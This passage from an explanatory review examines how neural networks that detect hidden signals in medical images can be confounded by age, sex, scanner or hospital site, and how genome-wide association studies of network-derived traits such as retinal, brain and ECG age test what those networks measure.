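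Gender also seems to be related to connectivity in children. *Functional brain networks are associated with both sex and gender in children* (Dhamala, Bassett and colleagues, 2024) found that sex was associated mainly with networks for movement, vision, control and emotion, while the associations with gender were spread more widely across the brain. In *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy*, a 2025 study of preadolescents, classifiers based on connectivity predicted sex better in children whose gender was more closely aligned with their sex. Classifiers based on cortical thickness or volume showed no such difference.

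These associations do not establish what causes what. Children's experiences of gender could shape their connectivity, their connectivity could influence their sense of gender, or hormones could affect both. Scanning the same children repeatedly, and measuring their hormones and gender at each visit, would show which changes come first.

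## Testing whether a signal is only age, sex or another known fact

A network that seems to detect sex in brain scans may only be measuring head size, and age can confound the study of almost every other signal in this field. Researchers have several ways to check whether a network is only detecting a known fact like age or head size, but each can hide a real signal or make a false one look real.

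### An image that reveals only age

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people aged 50 and 1,000 aged 70. A disease affects 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older one, so 50 of the younger people and 200 of the older people have it. The photographs reveal a person's age and nothing else. A network trained to predict the disease will give every 70-year-old a higher score than every 50-year-old.

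Of the 250 people with the disease, 80% are 70 years old, compared with 46% of the 1,750 people without it. By the formula used earlier for X-ray views, predicting the disease from age alone gives an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.46)/2 = 0.67. Age alone predicted heart attacks and strokes about as well in the Google study.

A covariate baseline would show whether the signal is only age. Researchers train one model on the known facts, another on the image and a third on both. Here all three have an AUC of 0.67, so adding the image does not improve on the prediction from age alone.

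Stratifying by age means calculating the AUC separately within each age group. A network that reads only age gives everyone aged 70 the same score, so its AUC in that group is 0.5. In a group aged 60 to 79, the network can still raise its AUC by distinguishing older patients from younger ones, but a one-year group may contain too few patients.

Matching means pairing each person who has the disease with a healthy person of the same age. The healthy group then has 50 people aged 50 and 200 aged 70, so 80% of each group is aged 70 and the AUC falls to 0.5. However, matching leaves 1,500 healthy people out of the analysis. It can also produce unusual groups, as it did in the studies of brain size.

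Matching only the test patients by age can understate how much the image shows about the disease. A network trained on unmatched patients may have learned a real sign of the disease as well as age. Its scores will still vary with age in the matched test, where age no longer helps identify the disease, and this noise obscures the real sign. Retraining on matched patients avoids this but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

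### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Matching on age and sex may not be enough. The hip-fracture study by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much the choice of facts matters. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network had an AUC of 0.78. They then tested it on groups of patients matched on more and more facts.

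| Healthy patients chosen to match the fracture patients on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus the scanner, department and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

The network could identify the scanner almost perfectly, and the hospital sent patients to different scanners depending on how ill they seemed. A team that checked only for age and sex would have missed this and concluded that the network could detect fractures.

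A baseline of patient facts alone would also have been misleading. Those facts gave an AUC of 0.79, and adding the image raised it to 0.86. But hospital facts alone gave 0.89, and adding the image to those did not help. A gain over a baseline means only that the image contains something the baseline lacks, which could be the make of the machine rather than a new signal.

Matching does not remove a real signal. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer facts were available to match on. That network was trained on more fractures and used high-resolution images of the hip joint. The New York network used small images reduced to ten summary numbers, so it may have lacked the detail needed to find a fracture.

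### Beer, beans and knees

In the refried-bean study mentioned earlier, Hill, Koback and Schilling at the American hospital system Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from 4,789 people to predict who avoided beer or refried beans (recounted in Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

The team traced the predictions to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinic, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The images came from five centres. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy which centre took a knee X-ray, and that patients differed between centres. A network that recognises the centre can partly predict anything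 that varies between centres, which could include diet.

Removing differences between sites or manufacturers barely helped, because the networks used other patterns instead. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. However, Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the team's caution that being able to learn a variable does not prove that a network uses it for another task.

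Predicting beer drinking from knee images gave an AUC of 0.73, higher than the 0.70 for predicting heart attacks and strokes from retinal photographs. A reader couldn't tell from the AUCs alone that heart disease has a plausible link to the retina while beer drinking has none to the knee.

### Changing the mix of patients

Researchers can also create an imbalance between groups, instead of removing one, and see how the network responds. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this with echocardiograms in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks on ultrasound videos from Stanford and Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

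A network trained at Stanford predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Its AUCs for race were lower, at 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

The team then varied the balance of sex, age and race in the training data. In a set with an 80% imbalance, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the balance of sex or age. Changing the racial mix hardly affected predictions of sex (AUC 0.81 to 0.83) or of being over 65 (AUC 0.80 to 0.84).

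The top of that range is less surprising given that, at full imbalance, every White patient is a man and everyone else is a woman. Predicting race is then the same task as predicting sex. The test patients must have had the same imbalance, because a network that recognised only sex would otherwise do little better than chance. In the hospital's population, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so predicting race from sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.52.

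The experiment therefore shows that a network can use sex or age to predict race, but not how much the original networks did so. Better evidence comes from a covariate baseline that uses only each patient's diagnoses. It separated White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.59 for the Cedars-Sinai network. When Duffy and colleagues combined four views of the heart, the network's AUC rose to 0.71. Measured by squared effect size, the diagnoses account for about 30% of that separation, so something else in the videos also correlates with race.

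The result was very different for X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race far better than any set of patient facts the team tried. One reason for the difference may be that an echocardiogram shows little except the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could predict race from heart MRI scans with very high accuracy. Accuracy stayed high when the heart was removed from the images, but was lower when they showed only the heart. The heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts.

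### When the known fact is badly measured

All these tests assume that the records are right. Suppose the two groups of 1,000 in the first example are non-smokers and smokers, still with disease rates of 5% and 20%. Suppose also that the image reveals only whether a person smokes, and that the records put one person in five in the wrong group.

The recorded smoking status now has an AUC of 0.60, while the image still has 0.67. The image does better only because it shows smoking status more accurately than the records do, but the gap looks like extra information about the disease. Matching on recorded smoking does not help much. The image still has an AUC of 0.61 after matching, because 80% of the diseased group are actually smokers, compared with 58% of their matched controls.

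*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem using ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33.

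A formula gives the size of this false association. Let γ be the correlation between the image's signal and the true covariate, β the correlation between the disease and the true covariate, and r the reliability of the records, meaning the share of their variation that reflects the truth. If the image and the disease have no other connection, the model in Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, implies that the correlation left after adjustment is

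γβ(1 − r)/√((1 − rγ²)(1 − rβ²)).

The formula gives zero when the records are perfect (r = 1) and the full γβ when they are useless (r = 0). With γ = β = 0.7 and the heat ratings' reliability of r = 0.4, it gives 0.37, close to the simulated 0.33.

Large samples make a false conclusion more likely because even a small leftover association becomes statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 people, weak correlations and a fairly good reliability of 0.8, a redundant predictor appeared useful 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Many studies of hidden signals are this large, and they often adjust for only a single blood pressure reading or a yes-or-no question about diabetes. A small but statistically significant gain from an image is therefore weak evidence that the image adds new information.

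### Adjusting for too much

The opposite error is to adjust for part of the signal itself. *Not always towards the null* describes overadjustment, in which adjusting for a variable increases bias. It cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors had adjusted for all of them at once.

Kidney disease can raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure narrows the retinal arteries. Blood pressure is then a step on the causal path from the disease to the retinal photograph, and adjusting for it removes a real sign of kidney disease. But high blood pressure can also cause kidney disease, which makes it a confounder that researchers should adjust for. Researchers cannot tell which is right from the data alone because, as Zoh and colleagues point out, both causal structures produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. They have to decide from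 what they know about the disease, and reporting the result with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much depends on that decision.

Regressing a covariate out of the data removed part of the real sex difference in the brain studies, and it can also add the covariate to features that did not contain it. Suppose a feature is 0 for half the patients and 1 for the rest, regardless of age. A line fitted to real data will have a slight slope by chance, say 0.001 per year. After subtraction, a patient whose value was 0 has −0.050 at age 50 and −0.070 at age 70. A straight-line model cannot use these decimals, but a decision tree can recover the exact age from them.

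Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage*. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a probable case, in which models predicted cognitive test scores better after age, sex and education were removed. Removing useful information should not improve a prediction, so an improvement is a warning sign.

### Erasing age and sex from a network's features

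A foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers called features. Researchers can remove the part of the list that tracks age, retrain a simple disease classifier on the rest and see how much accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall because the classifier used age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or because the disease changes the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes real signs of the disease.

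Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a test to distinguish these explanations.

1. Average the features of people aged 60 and over, and subtract the average for younger people. The result is a direction, d. Do the same for men and women.
2. Remove each direction from every image's features. If x is the list of features and d has length 1, the new list is x − (x · d)d. For example, with x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), x · d is 2 and the new list is (0.8, −0.6). With two directions, first make them perpendicular.
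3. Retrain the classifier and calculate the change in AUC, Δ. A negative Δ is a loss.
4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age is within two years. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on these pairs alone to get Δₘ.
5. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient at random, and repeat the erasure. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, and this control measures how much.

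The result is the excess loss,

E = Δₘ − (average Δₘ over 20 shuffles),

which Sharma averages over 20 different sets of pairs. In matched patients, age and sex no longer predict the disease, so a shortcut should give an E near zero. A real overlap between ageing and disease should still give a loss.

Sharma tested three foundation models on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays. Each row of the table gives the range across the three models. The last two columns show the loss beyond the shuffled control.

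| Disease and dataset | AUC lost before matching | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | 0–0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH X-rays | 0.016–0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH X-rays | 0.013–0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

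The largest losses were in PAPILA, where the healthy people are younger than the patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Matching on age alone removed these losses. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned something besides age. In the second and third rows, matching on age left a small loss that seemed to reflect real biology until Sharma also matched on sex.

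Sharma concludes that every loss is best explained as a shortcut. There is good evidence that age and sex caused most of the loss, but the test could easily miss a real overlap. To check its sensitivity, Sharma altered the features of eyes with glaucoma so that they looked older, whatever the patient's age. Erasure then lowered AUC by 0.125 across all patients, but the matched test showed a drop of only 0.007 because the classifier rebuilt most of the lost information from related features. With an alteration half as large, the matched test showed a drop of 0.004.

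That is below the test's resolution of 0.005, which Sharma set because a pure age shortcut sometimes produced a false excess of that size. The resolution is coarser for PAPILA, which had only 79 matched pairs. One model's E there ranged from −0.006 to +0.041 depending on which patients were paired.

The erasure also removes only linear information about age and sex. Afterwards, linear classifiers could no longer identify either, but a small neural network could still tell whether people in ODIR-5K were over 60, with an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.722 before. A nonlinear disease model could therefore still use age. Because Sharma did not match patients on camera or hospital, the test would not have exposed cues like those found in the hip and knee X-rays.

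A simpler check needs only a model's scores. If a glaucoma score rises with age among people who do not have glaucoma, the model is probably responding to age. In PAPILA, the correlation between score and age in this group was 0.26 for RETFound, a retinal foundation model. Further training on the dataset raised the correlation to between 0.47 and 0.50 without improving the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, so someone checking only the AUC would not have noticed that the model depended more on age.

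### Comparing heat maps for disease and sex

Erasure works on a network's internal features, so it doesn't show where in the image a signal lies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for shortcuts by comparing heat maps from a disease model suspected of using one, a model trained to predict sex, and a baseline disease model trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women.

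The researchers divide each image into regions and rank them by how strongly each model's heat map highlights them. They take each region's median rank across all the test images, then subtract from the suspect model's and the sex model's ranks whatever the baseline's ranks can predict. If the remainders correlate, the suspect model highlights the same places as the sex model for reasons the disease does not explain.

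To test this, the team built a shortcut into chest X-ray data. Of 5,000 training images with fluid around the lungs, 4,975 were of women, and of 5,000 without it, 4,975 were of men. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. With a similar imbalance in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As the team made the X-ray data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero.

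By contrast, the information about sex in one of the X-ray networks hardly changed. A simple classifier could predict sex from the network's features with an AUC of 0.92 when the network was trained on imbalanced data and 0.91 when it was trained on balanced data. This supports the earlier point about race, that a network can encode a trait without relying on it.

Real datasets are rarely so lopsided, and the method has the same weaknesses as heat maps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that even the bean predictions had spurious saliency maps. Two models may also highlight the same region but use different features in it. The team's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring parts of a heat map tend to be similar, so its p-values are probably too small.

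Achara and colleagues also tested for the shortcut more directly, by reducing the influence of the regions they had identified. In photographs of faces, where the networks had learned to use gender to predict hair colour, this raised one network's accuracy from 21% to 75% in the group it had classified least accurately. In chest X-rays, it raised one network's accuracy from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered the other's. The team suggests that signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, so there would be no single region to suppress.

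## Genetic studies of traits measured by neural networks

Matching and adjustment depend on hospital records, which may omit an important confounder. Genes provide a different kind of evidence because people inherit their DNA variants at conception, so illness, treatment and the choice of camera can't change them. If people with a certain variant tend to get higher scores from a network, and the variant lies near a gene of known function, that gene is a clue to what the network measures. For example, a link to a heart-muscle gene suggests that an ECG network's output depends on the heart muscle and not just on the make of the recorder.

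### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of genetic variants for a link with one trait, in these studies a neural network's output. Most of them used UK Biobank, which has images, ECGs and DNA from the same volunteers.

1. Run the trained network on everyone's image and record one number per person, such as the retinal age gap.

2. Count each person's copies of each variant. People inherit one copy of their DNA from each parent, so the count is 0, 1 or 2.

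3. Fit a regression for each variant,

y = β₀ + βg + γ₁(age) + γ₂(sex) + … + ε,

where y is the trait, g is the number of copies and β is the average change in the trait per copy. The covariates usually include principal components, which are scores that summarise a person's ancestry from their DNA.

4. Test whether β differs from zero. Libiseller-Egger, Phelan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-derived cardiovascular age shares a genetic basis with other cardiac phenotypes*, found that each copy of a variant in the gene SIPA1L1 added 0.52 years to the age a network predicted from an ECG. That is about eight times the standard error, which gives a p-value near 10⁻¹⁵.

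5. Keep only variants with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A million independent tests at the usual 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false results, so researchers divide 0.05 by a million. Studies often test more variants than that, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests are not all independent.

6. Group linked variants. A variant that affects the trait makes its neighbours look significant too, so researchers merge them into one locus, a stretch of DNA that may contain several genes.

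7. Estimate the heritability, which here means the share of the trait's variation that all the measured variants account for together. Then repeat the study in other people to see whether the loci replicate.

A GWAS can detect very small effects. For a variant that accounts for a share q of the variation in a network's output, (β/standard error)² is about N × q, where N is the number of people. The threshold for significance is 29.7. With 45,000 people, a variant that accounts for only 0.07% of the variation can reach it, so a link can be well established and still explain almost none of the variation.

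### A trait that doctors can measure

Alipanahi, Hormozdiari and colleagues at Google tested this approach on the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, which ophthalmologists already measure. The ratio is the height of the hollow in the optic disc divided by the height of the whole disc, and a high ratio is a sign of glaucoma. In *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (2020), they trained a network on 81,830 photographs graded by eye specialists, then used it to measure the ratio in 65,680 UK Biobank participants.

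A genome-wide association study (GWAS) of the network's measurements found 156 loci, 92 of them new, and a heritability of 0.43. In an earlier study, two ophthalmologists graded photographs of 67,040 UK Biobank participants by hand, and a GWAS of their grades found 65 loci. The network's measurements recovered 62 of these. Since both studies used the same volunteers, the overlap mainly shows that the network and the doctors measured the same thing.

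Tests on other people provide better evidence for the loci themselves. The GWAS of the network's measurements found all 22 loci identified in a separate study of 23,899 Europeans. A genetic score built from the variants also explained 10.6% of the variation in the ratio among 5,868 people in Norfolk, England. A laser scanner had measured the ratio in that group, so quirks of the network or of fundus photographs could not have produced the match.

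The network does not have to measure the trait perfectly. If its output has a correlation R with the true trait, and its errors are unrelated to genes, a GWAS of N people has about the same power as a GWAS of N × R² people whose trait was measured perfectly. When Alipanahi and colleagues retrained the network on fewer than 8,000 photographs, its correlation with expert grades fell from 0.89 to 0.83. By this formula the effective sample shrank by about 13%, and the number of loci fell from 156 to 131. Random errors therefore reduce the number of loci a GWAS finds without creating false ones, but errors that depend on a person's genes, such as those caused by eye colour, can create false associations.

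### Genes linked to the retinal age gap

The retinal age gap is harder to interpret because nobody knows which feature of the body it measures. In *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis* (2023), Ahadi, Wilson and colleagues trained a network on American retinal photographs and calculated the gap for 45,444 UK Biobank participants. They found 12 loci associated with the gap and estimated its heritability at 0.11.

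The strongest locus spans 650,000 letters of DNA and contains the genes SH3YL1, ACP1 and ALKAL2. A statistical comparison of linked variants identified one small deletion as the likely cause, with a probability above 99.9%. The deletion lies inside SH3YL1, but in human tissue samples it was associated with changes in the activity of all three genes.

The team chose ALKAL2 for an experiment because earlier research had found that flies lived longer when Alk, which the team treats as the gene's counterpart in flies, was suppressed. They suppressed Alk in the flies' nerve cells, waited two weeks, put the flies in a dark tube with a light at one end and counted how many were near the light after a minute. The treated flies did better than the controls (p = 0.009 and 0.006 for two methods of suppressing Alk).

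The experiment is evidence that Alk affects how well ageing flies respond to light. It does not establish that ALKAL2 is the gene responsible for the human result, because the team did not test the other two genes, and the evidence that the deletion affects ALKAL2 came from the spinal cord, not the retina.

Colour is another possible explanation. In *iGWAS*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a GWAS on the average colour of the central retina and found 34 loci, including one at SH3YL1. The strongest locus for retinal age may therefore affect how the retina looks in a photograph, whether or not it affects ageing. Ahadi and colleagues also found a link to OCA2, a gene for eye pigmentation, which fits the pigmentation link that Trofimova and colleagues reported. Trofimova's team also linked the gap to genes involved in longevity, metabolism and the degeneration of nerve cells, and their results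 pointed to the retinal vessels more in women than in men.

Huang, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic determinants of biological age estimated by deep learning applied to retinal images*, tried to replicate their results outside UK Biobank. They studied 31,271 UK Biobank participants and 8,034 people in GoDARTS, a Scottish study, and found 13 loci when they combined the two groups. The genetic correlation between the groups was 0.67, where 1 means that the same variants affect the gap in the same way in both. The p-value of 0.021 implies a confidence interval from about 0.1 to above 1, so the genes overlap to some extent, but how much is unclear.

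### Genes linked to brain age

Genetic studies of brain scans have given more consistent results. *Brain age prediction using deep learning uncovers associated sequence variants* (Jonsson, Bjornsdottir and colleagues, 2019) found two variants linked to the gap between predicted and real age, using 12,378 people for discovery and 4,456 for replication. *Genetic architecture of brain age and its causal relations* (2023) found eight loci. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci* (2025) found 59 loci, 39 of them new, in up to 56,348 people. In the 2025 study, the heritability of the brain age gap was 23% to 29%, about twice that of the retinal age gap.

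All three studies identified the region around MAPT, the gene for tau, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In the 2023 study, each copy of one variant there was associated with a brain that looked about three months older. MAPT is a plausible link to brain ageing, but the region includes a long stretch of DNA that is reversed in some people. People inherit such a stretch almost as a unit, so another gene in it could be the cause.

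The other variant in the 2019 study, near the gene KCNK2, suggests a more specific feature because it is associated with narrower grooves in the surface of the brain. Researchers can measure the width of these grooves on a scan without a neural network.

### Features that a network invents

A GWAS of the age gap leaves out information in an image that is unrelated to age. Some researchers therefore use a network to summarise the whole image as a list of features, then run a GWAS on those features.

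A method called transferGWAS uses a network already trained for another purpose. Its first application, to retinal photographs, found 60 loci, including 7 new candidates for eye traits. Rakowski, Monti and Lippert (2024), in *TransferGWAS of T1-weighted brain MRI data from UK Biobank*, applied it to 36,311 brain scans, using networks trained on other brain scans and on everyday photographs. They found 289 loci. Some were already linked to bone density and probably appeared because the scans also show the skull.

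The iGWAS method trains a new network, without labels, to recognise which two retinas belong to the same person. It turns each photograph into 128 numbers and learns a template list for each person. For each photograph, training reduces

loss = −ln[e^(s cos(θ + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s cos θⱼ))],

where θ is the angle between the photograph's list and its owner's template, and θⱼ is its angle to the template of another person j. The margin m makes the task harder, since the photograph has to be closer to its owner's template by a set amount. The scale s controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle.

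This task favours features that are similar in a person's two eyes but differ between people. Pigment fits that description well, and most of the 14 loci that Xie and colleagues found lie near pigmentation genes. They accepted a variant only if it passed the significance threshold in both eyes. They describe the second eye as a replication, but both eyes have the same DNA, so a chance association in one is likely to appear in the other. A stricter check divides the threshold by 128, the number of features, and 13 of the 14 loci pass it in at least one eye.

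In *Unsupervised representation learning on high-dimensional clinical data improves genomic discovery and prediction*, Yun, Cosentino and colleagues (2024) applied a method called REGLE to recordings of people's breathing and pulse. REGLE uses an autoencoder like those described earlier for ECGs. In *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants of the electrocardiogram*, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to reduce each person's typical heartbeat to 20 features.

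| Study | Data | People | Loci | New loci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Retinal photographs | 65,629 | 14 | 3 |
| Rakowski and colleagues | Brain scans | 36,311 | 289 | 11 |
| Yun and colleagues | Breathing curves | about 325,000 | 575 | 65 |
| Yun and colleagues | Pulse curves | about 141,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Sieliwonczyk and colleagues | ECGs | 31,118 | 65 | 6 |

These totals do not rank the methods. Patel, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A review of self-supervised imaging phenotypes for genome-wide association studies*, point out that the number of loci also depends on the number of features, the sample size and the definition of "new". They recommend comparing invented features with standard measurements in the same people.

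The breathing study compared five standard lung measurements with five invented features. The standard measurements led to 613 loci and the invented features to 575, but only 32 of the 613 were new. Yun and colleagues then gave the standard measurements to the part of the autoencoder that redraws the curve, so the invented features only had to capture what those measurements left out. Adding two such features raised the total from 613 to 659. When the team varied one of them, the falling part of the breathing curve became wider or narrower, while the curve's peak and total volume stayed about the same. A feature like this could probably become a simple measurement.

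Few of the new loci have strong replication. In *Autoencoder-based phenotyping of ophthalmic images highlights genetic loci influencing retinal morphology*, Sergouniotis, Diakite and colleagues (2024) found 118 loci for features of retinal OCT scans in 31,135 people, and 41 of them replicated. Replication groups are usually smaller than the original group, so some real loci will fail to replicate. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues checked their new loci in 18,987 people whose ECGs became available later, but counted any locus with a p-value below 0.05 as replicated.

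### Heart muscle, conduction or body size

Genetic studies of traits that neural networks measure from ECGs have found genes involved in the heart's muscle and electrical system, along with some involved in body size. In *Genetic Susceptibility to Atrial Fibrillation Identified via Deep Learning of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) used a network to estimate the five-year risk of developing atrial fibrillation in 39,986 UK Biobank participants who did not have the disorder.

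The researchers found four loci. One contains TTN, the gene for titin, a protein that gives heart muscle its structure and elasticity. Another contains SCN10A and SCN5A, genes for sodium channels that help carry the heartbeat's electrical signal. Earlier studies had linked all three genes to atrial fibrillation. The other two loci, near VGLL2 and EXT1, had previously been linked to height but not to atrial fibrillation.

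For comparison, the team also ran a GWAS on risk estimates from the clinical score CHARGE-AF. It found 19 loci, none of which earlier studies had linked to atrial fibrillation. The team concluded that the network captures biology more specific to the disease than the score does.

The individual genes support this, but the overall figures are less clear. The genetic correlation with atrial fibrillation was 0.35 for the network and 0.19 for the clinical score, but the difference is about as large as its standard error. A genetic score built from the clinical estimates predicted new cases slightly better than one built from the network's estimates, with hazard ratios of 1.12 and 1.07 per standard deviation.

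Wang, Khurshid and colleagues tested whether particular traits affect the network's output using Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. If being taller raises the predicted risk, variants that make people taller should raise it in proportion to their effect on height. All five versions of the test supported an effect of height, and four supported an effect of P-wave duration.

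The P-wave result supports the theory that slow conduction through the atria is part of the signal for atrial fibrillation. Height is more than a shortcut because it is a risk factor for the disorder, but a doctor can measure it without a neural network.

VGLL2 was also among the eight loci that Libiseller-Egger and colleagues found for the ECG age gap in 34,432 people. Others included TTN, SCN5A, SCN10A and CAMK2D, which helps control calcium in heart muscle. The gap's heritability was about 12%. Their loci were near none of those from a GWAS of longevity and only two from a GWAS of the length of telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes that shorten with age. The gap therefore seems to reflect the state of the heart more than a general rate of ageing. Their main analysis did not adjust for height, so body size could explain some of the link to VGLL2.

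Genetic studies can also test whether a network measures the trait it is said to measure. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* included a GWAS of estimated atrial size and function in 33,245 people and found 12 loci. The strongest was near PLN, a gene that other studies have linked to ECG measurements, heart failure and atrial fibrillation. The genetic correlations between the ECG estimates and MRI measurements of the same quantities were only 0.34 to 0.62.

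Random error in the ECG estimates cannot explain such low genetic correlations. It weakens an ordinary correlation, but a genetic correlation compares only the effects of genetic variants, which random error does not change on average. The ECG estimates must therefore depend partly on genes that do not affect the size or function of the atrium in the same way, perhaps genes for electrical conduction.

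### Ancestry and eye colour

Ancestry can produce a false link between a variant and a trait if two groups in a study differ in how common the variant is and also, for unrelated reasons, in the trait. To limit this, researchers usually include only people of European ancestry and adjust for principal components. They can then estimate how much confounding remains, because real effects spread over many genes raise the test statistics most for variants with many linked neighbours, while ancestry tends to raise them all equally. An estimate of 1 means no confounding remains. The estimate was 1.02 for retinal age and 1.06 for the cup-to-disc ratio, so ancestry explains few of those results.

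In *Deep-learning-derived glaucoma-related endophenotypes enable novel genome-wide genetic and functional discovery*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied retinal scan features from a network trained on people with glaucoma. They found 36 genetic loci in Europeans and 43 after adding African and Asian groups. The results may not apply to other populations.

Adjusting for ancestry does not remove the effect of pigment, because eye colour also varies among Europeans. A pigmentation gene changes the photograph, so its association with the network's output can be real even if the gene has nothing to do with the intended trait. Xie and colleagues note that the pigmentation genes HERC2 and OCA2 were also the strongest result in studies of the optic disc and the retinal vessels. Ahadi and colleagues cite evidence that eye colour affects estimates of image quality, which could affect a network's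 errors.

Researchers could rerun the retinal age GWAS with each person's measured retinal colour as a covariate. If the link to SH3YL1 disappeared, colour would probably explain it. But if ageing itself changes the colour of the retina, this adjustment would also remove part of the real signal.

### Features that change between training runs

A network that learns its own features may learn different ones when researchers retrain it. Suppose one run produces two uncorrelated features, a and b, and a second run produces (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both pairs contain the same information. If a variant has a correlation of 0.03 with a and none with b, then in 45,000 people its test value for a is 45,000 × 0.03² = 40.5, well above the 29.7 needed. In the second run, the effect is split between the two features, so each has a test value of only about 20 and the GWAS misses the variant.

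Testing the features together avoids this. The combined value is 40.5 in both runs, which gives a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for two features. Patel and colleagues describe several such methods. A joint result is harder to interpret, however, because it does not tie the variant to one feature.

Yun and colleagues report that their features were highly consistent when they trained the autoencoder from different starting points. A named trait, such as brain age, is easier to compare between runs than a feature the network invents. In the 2023 brain-age study, the leading genetic variants had similar effects across five separate parts of the data. However, Patel and colleagues conclude that researchers have not established how well invented features reproduce across studies, scanners and populations.

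### From a gene to a mechanism

Even a well-replicated locus may not identify the right gene. The strongest variant for ECG age lies in SIPA1L1, but Libiseller-Egger and colleagues note that it might instead act on RGS6, a gene about 200,000 base pairs away that helps control heart rate. Their 15 strongest loci, including seven that fell short of the usual significance threshold, accounted for about 15% of the heritability, or less than 2% of the variation in the gap between ECG age and actual age.

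Identifying the right gene would not reveal which part of the ECG or photograph the network uses. TTN, for example, could affect the P wave, the QRS complex or both. To find out, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues compared the average heartbeats of people in the top and bottom 1% of genetic risk at each locus. The differences were visible but subtle, and they expect larger samples to give clearer results. If one locus consistently widened the P wave by a few milliseconds, cardiologists could measure that width and compare it with the network's prediction.

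## Signals that became named, measurable features

A more direct way to develop a biomarker is to find the visible feature behind a network's output, define it, and check whether people can measure it without the network. Researchers have come closest to this with microscope slides of bowel cancer.

### Tumour cells beside fat

After surgery for bowel cancer, pathologists examine thin, stained slices of the tumour. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from these slices which patients would die of the cancer. They used 3,652 cases from Graz, Austria, all at stage II or III, when the cancer has not yet spread to distant organs.

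The network gives each patient a risk score, f(X), based on small square patches sampled from the tumour. Whenever a patient dies of the cancer during follow-up, the training program calculates

e^f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(Xⱼ),

where i is the patient who died and the sum covers everyone still being followed at that time, including patient i. Training makes the product of these fractions as large as possible. If three patients remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the one with 2 dies, the fraction is 0.67. Equal scores would have given 0.33. The network therefore learns to give high scores to people who die early, although nobody tells it what a dangerous tumour looks like.

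The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 in 1,239 held-out cases and 0.69 in 738 later cases from the same institute. Stage, grade and other standard facts explained only 18% of the variation in its scores, so most of what the network used was still unknown. The team looked for the rest in four steps.

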